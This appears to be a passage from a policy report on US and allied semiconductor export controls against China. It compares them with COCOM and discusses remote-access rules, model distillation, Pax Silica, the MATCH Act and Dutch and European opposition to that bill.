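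The controls still put Chinese firms at a disadvantage. SMIC gets fewer usable chips from each batch than its Taiwanese rival TSMC. In 2023 one AI expert estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 of Nvidia's H800s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, to match 1,000 of the H100s available to American firms. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. On Hanson's reading, COCOM's achievement was also delay, but delay is worth less against a country that uses the time to build its own suppliers.

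Allies also have less reason to cooperate than they did during the Cold War. The Soviet army stood on Western Europe's border, while the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10 per cent of COCOM members' total trade, but China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The chairman of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said that if the company gave up the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover."

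The Soviet Union had little to retaliate with, but China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. It has warned South Korean firms that they could lose access to Chinese rare earths if they use them in equipment for US military contractors. It can also penalise individual companies and delay their mergers. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and of chip design software, but by August it had allowed them again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on minerals. A smaller ally would find such pressure harder to resist.

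### Is a formal regime still worth having?

Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new multilateral regime. They think it would force governments to choose openly between the United States and China, and that if some, such as South Korea, declined to join, Washington would turn to sanctions against them. They are responding to Wolf and Weinstein's "techno-democracies" proposal rather than Benson and Mouradian's ETSR, but part of their argument applies to both. They warn that consensus gets harder as controls move away from items with direct military use, and they cite supply chain resilience as a goal that goes too far. The ETSR would include supply chains from the start.

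Lind and Mastanduno also concede that a standing body could make controls more uniform and easier to enforce. COCOM's decisions applied to all members at once. The United States announced its recent controls before its allies did, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile chips, chemicals and DUV machines. Of the disadvantages Lind and Mastanduno identify in today's controls, the lack of a body like COCOM is the one a new regime could most directly fix.

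In *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, Marks argues instead that COCOM did a great deal to win the Cold War and that a new version is the only path to effective controls on China. His historical claim goes beyond the evidence. He observes that Russia after 1989 looked like America in the early 1950s, but central planning could have produced that without an embargo. He also accepts that controls will work less well against China because its economy is so closely tied to the West's.

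Marks also wants to fix COCOM's lack of enforcement. He suggests that Congress let American exporters sue anyone who evades the rules and recover three times their losses. This would give companies a strong reason to look for cheating like Toshiba Machine's. But many of the defendants would be firms in allied countries, whose governments would probably react to the lawsuits much as they did to the pipeline sanctions.

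The best argument for a new regime is that it could be small. The United States and a few close allies make nearly all the most advanced chipmaking tools, and even Lind and Mastanduno agree that this favours cooperation. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, urge Washington to persuade its partners to join in controlling these tools. The tools are harder to smuggle than chips, although Toshiba Machine's 220-tonne exports show that even large machines can get through if officials don't check the paperwork. The tools also need maintenance and software updates, so a supplier has some influence after the sale.

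Klement (2026) draws on a European Commission study in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, an investment newsletter, to argue that American controls mostly shifted sales to suppliers in other countries. American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 per cent after 2020, while other countries' exports to China rose. China's share of the global industry rose by 18 per cent between 2017 and 2023. Much of that period came before Japan and the Netherlands tightened their rules, so these figures mainly reflect the United States acting alone.

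The ETSR's wider scope could help hold a small group together. The Biden administration kept the cooperation of South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers by granting waivers that let them keep supplying their factories in China, but the waivers weakened the embargo. ETSR members could instead compensate companies for lost sales through subsidies or guaranteed orders elsewhere. The compensation would have to be large, because the American aid that encouraged cooperation with COCOM in its early years was soon worth less than Western Europe's trade with the East.

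The same breadth could also stall negotiations, because a government unhappy with its share of a subsidy programme could hold up an export control. Members could limit this risk by deciding on subsidies and controls separately and using industrial support mainly to make up for losses from the controls. If they had to agree on a common industrial strategy first, the ETSR would probably be harder to create than COCOM was.

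### Rented computing power and copied models

COCOM's members controlled goods that crossed a border, but a Chinese company that wants to train an AI model can rent time on chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. For years this was legal even when the company could not have bought the same chips.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close this gap in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final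 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s by Nvidia's published figures. Operators must count linked data centres together, and a data centre that starts serving such customers later needs a licence at that point. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

This controls how a buyer uses a product, and governments could add a similar control to a multilateral regime. It would be hard to enforce, because data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and officials have to trust what the data centres report, much as Japanese officials trusted Toshiba Machine.

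Membership would be a problem as well. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts American-owned companies. None of these countries belonged to COCOM, and a regime of chip and tool producers would leave most of them out. The department says it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. Without a joint arrangement with these countries, the United States is again relying on its own extraterritorial power.

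Models are even harder to control, because a developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without obtaining the model. This is done by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters's sources disagreed about its importance. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

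No committee could review the millions of questions that customers put to a model each day. Governments could require AI companies to verify customers' identities and share warnings about suspicious accounts, but this would resemble banking supervision more than COCOM's licensing. Controlling model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would not stop distillation, and the United States has given up on such controls for now. The November rule formally removed a Biden-era control, which the government had never enforced.

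In October 2026 China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, but licensing would let Beijing withhold AI technology as well as minerals in a dispute.

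## How have allied governments responded?

No allied government appears to have responded publicly to Benson and Mouradian's report, and none has proposed creating the ETSR. In response to U.S. requests on chips, allied governments have mostly been willing to control particular technologies under their own laws, but they have objected when the United States tried to decide for them.

### National controls since 2023

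Japan announced licensing rules for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 31 March 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. Exporters could use simplified licences for 42 friendly countries and regions, but needed individual approval for everywhere else, including China. The Dutch government told its parliament of similar plans on 8 March, and its rules took effect on 1 September. They covered ASML's more capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print finer circuits by placing a film of water between the lens and the wafer, and some equipment for depositing thin layers of material. The Netherlands was already withholding licences for ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light.

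Neither set of rules names China. This gave Beijing less of a pretext to retaliate and left each ministry free to decide individual cases. It also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strict the rules are, because that depends on licensing decisions that governments rarely publish. A good deal of trade clearly continued, with Chinese customers accounting for 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, according to annual report figures cited in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (Chen, 2026).

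In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over sales of two older ASML immersion lithography models to certain advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government put both models under its own licensing rules. This tightened Dutch law, but it also meant that ASML sought licenses from The Hague instead of Washington.

South Korea has not adopted equipment controls like those of Japan and the Netherlands. Its big memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, relied on American waivers for their factories in China. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would end these open-ended waivers, and it later replaced them with yearly approvals. South Korean firms therefore follow American rules closely.

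Taiwan, which cannot join Wassenaar, keeps its own lists of strategic goods and of restricted foreign buyers. In June 2025 it added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to the second list, so Taiwanese firms now need a licence to supply them.

In 2024 a wider group of countries, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, adopted closely matching national controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and the technology for a new type of transistor. Wassenaar's members had not reached the consensus needed to add these items to its control list. In September 2024 the United States adopted its own version and created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. If a country has equivalent controls on an item, American exporters can generally send it there without applying for a licence. The Commerce Department keeps a table showing which countries qualify for which items.

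This is the closest thing yet to a working alternative to Wassenaar. It gives governments a reason to join and doesn't require a treaty or a committee. But like Wassenaar, it coordinates only the list of controlled items and leaves each licensing decision to the national government.

### What allied laws allow

American officials can restrict exports to a named company, exports for a particular use, or the help that American citizens give a foreign factory. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston (2025) of CSIS compared these powers with those of allied governments and found gaps in the allies' controls on end users, end uses and services.

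EU export controls have gaps. Member states can require a licence for an unlisted product if it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. They can also add products to a national list for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did with ASML's machines. But the EU has no general counterpart to the American Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters cannot supply without a licence. Its rules on technical assistance also cover mainly weapons and military uses. A Dutch engineer who repairs a machine in a commercial chip factory may not need a licence unless the job involves a controlled part or controlled software.

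Japan publishes a list of foreign organisations that may be involved in weapons programmes, but it serves mainly to warn exporters to check whether they need a licence. Taiwan's list of restricted buyers is closer to the American model.

A government that wants to match American controls on SMIC may have to change its law first. The ETSR would face the same problem, because a joint decision to stop servicing a factory would have no effect in a country whose officials could not enforce it.

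### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain were among its first members, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands signed in June. Taiwan has endorsed the group without signing, and the EU was expected to join later, according to Sterling and Alper's Reuters report, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*.

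Members sign a legally non-binding declaration. They pledge to look for joint investments, protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, and cooperate on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

Pax Silica is the closest any government has come to the ETSR in subject matter, but it has no common control list or licensing procedure. COCOM was just as informal in law, yet its members had to get one another's approval before selling a listed item. Pax Silica does not require this of its members, which probably explains why so many could join so quickly.

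The group's membership would also be awkward for a control regime, because several members make no advanced chipmaking tools and India has close ties with Russia. But the group does include Singapore, which a regime limited to toolmakers would leave out.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration during a visit to Washington. On the same trip, he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress to object to an export control bill. He said the two countries shared the goal of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable.

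### The MATCH Act

The bill was the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which members of both parties had introduced in April 2026. Its House text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), sets a timetable for getting allies to adopt American controls and a penalty if they don't.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments, working with Defense and Energy, would identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools and components that China and other countries of concern cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The bill's minimum list includes DUV immersion machines. They would also identify key factories in those countries, including advanced chip plants and any Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment.

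American diplomats would then ask allied producers of such equipment for two kinds of control:

- For chokepoint equipment, allies would normally refuse exports to anywhere in China, and would require a licence for servicing. Existing factories that foreign companies own and run would be exempt, which would protect the South Korean and Taiwanese plants in China.
- For the key factories, allies would normally refuse almost any product that American export law can reach, and would again license servicing.

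The bill defines servicing broadly, to include repairs, installation, calibration, remote software updates, training and troubleshooting. Cutting off servicing would therefore gradually affect equipment that Chinese factories already own.

Allies would have 240 days to comply, and the Commerce Secretary could extend this once by up to 60 days. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) gave the period as 150 days in late November, which may come from a different version of the bill. In 2023, Japan took 114 days from announcing its controls to enforcing them and the Netherlands took 177, both after months of private talks and without having to create new powers over servicing or named companies. A deadline of 150 days would probably be too short for the Dutch, and even 240 would be tight if parliament had to pass a law.

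If any ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment exported from that country, either directly, by claiming authority over the machines, or indirectly, by restricting the American components inside them. Under ordinary American rules, a foreign product is usually exempt if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of its value. The MATCH Act would allow control of a machine containing any such parts. It would also cover machines containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology, a description that fits most modern electronics.

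Washington could lift these controls once the ally had adopted its own. If Washington later found that the ally had weakened its controls, even just by granting licences too freely, it would have to reimpose the US controls within 60 days. The act would expire after five years.

Any COCOM member could block an addition to the control list. Under the MATCH Act, allies could choose only whether their own officials or American ones enforced a list drawn up in Washington. The bill would let them use other controls with "the same practical effect", which would help governments that can't legally blacklist a company.

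### How the bill changed

In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a revised version as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. The changes in Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, are modest:

| | April text | June text |
|---|---|---|
| Role of allies in choosing equipment and factories | None specified | Washington must consult them |
| Minimum equipment list | Named categories, plus all tools, parts and software that the US or an ally already normally refuses to license | Named categories only |
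| Extending the deadline | State, Defense and Energy must agree | Commerce decides in coordination with them |
| Reports to Congress on allies' compliance | No specific provision for secrecy | May be confidential |
| Time for allies to comply | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Unchanged |
| If they do not | US controls apply | Unchanged |

The shorter minimum list reduces the number of items the departments must control, though they could add the others after their review. Confidential reports would make it easier for an ally to cooperate quietly, as several European governments did in COCOM's early years. Neither change addresses the main European complaint, because allies would be consulted but have no vote, and the American controls would still follow automatically.

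### The case for the bill

In the bill's opening section, its sponsors argue that AI is changing the military balance, that the United States and its allies have an advantage in the equipment needed to make advanced chips, and that China should not use allied technology to overcome that advantage. They are particularly concerned about Chinese toolmakers, which still buy foreign components for machines meant to replace foreign ones. They also want a "level global playing field". American toolmakers already face tighter restrictions than ASML, so they lose sales that a foreign competitor can still make.

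SMIC's unexpected success with DUV machines supports the basic argument for coordinating export controls. Sterling and Alper reported that the US and Dutch governments agreed on withholding the most advanced tools but disagreed about whether ASML could sell and service less advanced ones. Three years of negotiation had not resolved the disagreement.

### European opposition

Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the bill went "too far" because it also covered technology that cannot be used to make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). The bill's text largely supports this objection. Its controls on chokepoint equipment apply to all of China, so even a Chinese-owned factory making simple chips for cars would lose access. The sponsors would probably answer that the same machine can serve both purposes, and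 that nobody can be sure where it will end up or how its owner will use it.

The Dutch government also objects on sovereignty grounds. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November, "We don't want unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effects," according to a Reuters report cited by Chen in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December (Reuters, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*, 2026). President Macron, standing beside him, said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure, but did not mention the United States.

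Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden had already backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to a Politico report relayed in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the matter with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own industrial interest, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers. Zeiss warned that the bill would disproportionately burden European companies and could disrupt supply chains.

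After the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said the EU's existing controls were effective, with "no leakage" (also reported in Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026). Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the American complaint, which is mainly about sales that European rules permit.

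European officials also argue that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines. The Dutch parliament gave a similar warning in a letter to Congress, saying Washington could undermine the technological lead it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). This is plausible, but China is already spending heavily to replace foreign tools. The bill would give Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy local machines, but it would also make it harder for local toolmakers to get foreign parts. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

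Chen cites Reuters figures showing that ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, some of it from China. Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the bill would in effect ban ASML from selling new machines to China and from honouring its service contracts there. This is slightly overstated, because foreign-owned factories are exempt. Reiners also expects that China would retaliate against the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington.

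Europe has not decided what to do if the bill passes. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would still try to stop it from taking effect, and later called for a joint European response. Chen reports that Nicolas Forissier, the French trade minister, told Bloomberg that the EU could still use any of its instruments but that France would not act impulsively. Nieuws.nl's *Frankrijk deelt Nederlandse zorgen over de Match Act* (2026) also cites Bloomberg for the French position.

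One such instrument is the EU's anti-coercion law of 2023, which allows trade restrictions against a country that puts economic pressure on a member state. Another is its blocking statute, which can forbid European companies to obey listed foreign laws. Using the statute would put ASML under contradictory orders, as European firms were in the pipeline crisis of 1982. ASML could not easily defy Washington because it depends on American components.

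### The defence bill

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act every year, so members often attach measures to it that might fail alone. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July supporters were trying to add three export control bills aimed at China, and that Beijing denounced the move. Reiners names the MATCH Act as one of the three and says it looked unlikely to pass until November, when revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore strengthened supporters of tighter controls.

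On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the combined bill. The Dutch news agency ANP expected a vote in mid-December and saw almost no chance of defeat as long as the measure stayed attached to the defence bill, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026).

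Jetten planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported on 5 December that he would also appeal directly to Congress. Trump's view may matter even if the bill passes, because Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to apply it, and Trump has wanted good relations with China's president, Xi Jinping. Both House texts also include a clause stating that nothing in them directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice. The clause is in tension with the order to extend American controls, and an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands might try to rely on it. ASML would still have to plan for a later president who read the law more strictly.
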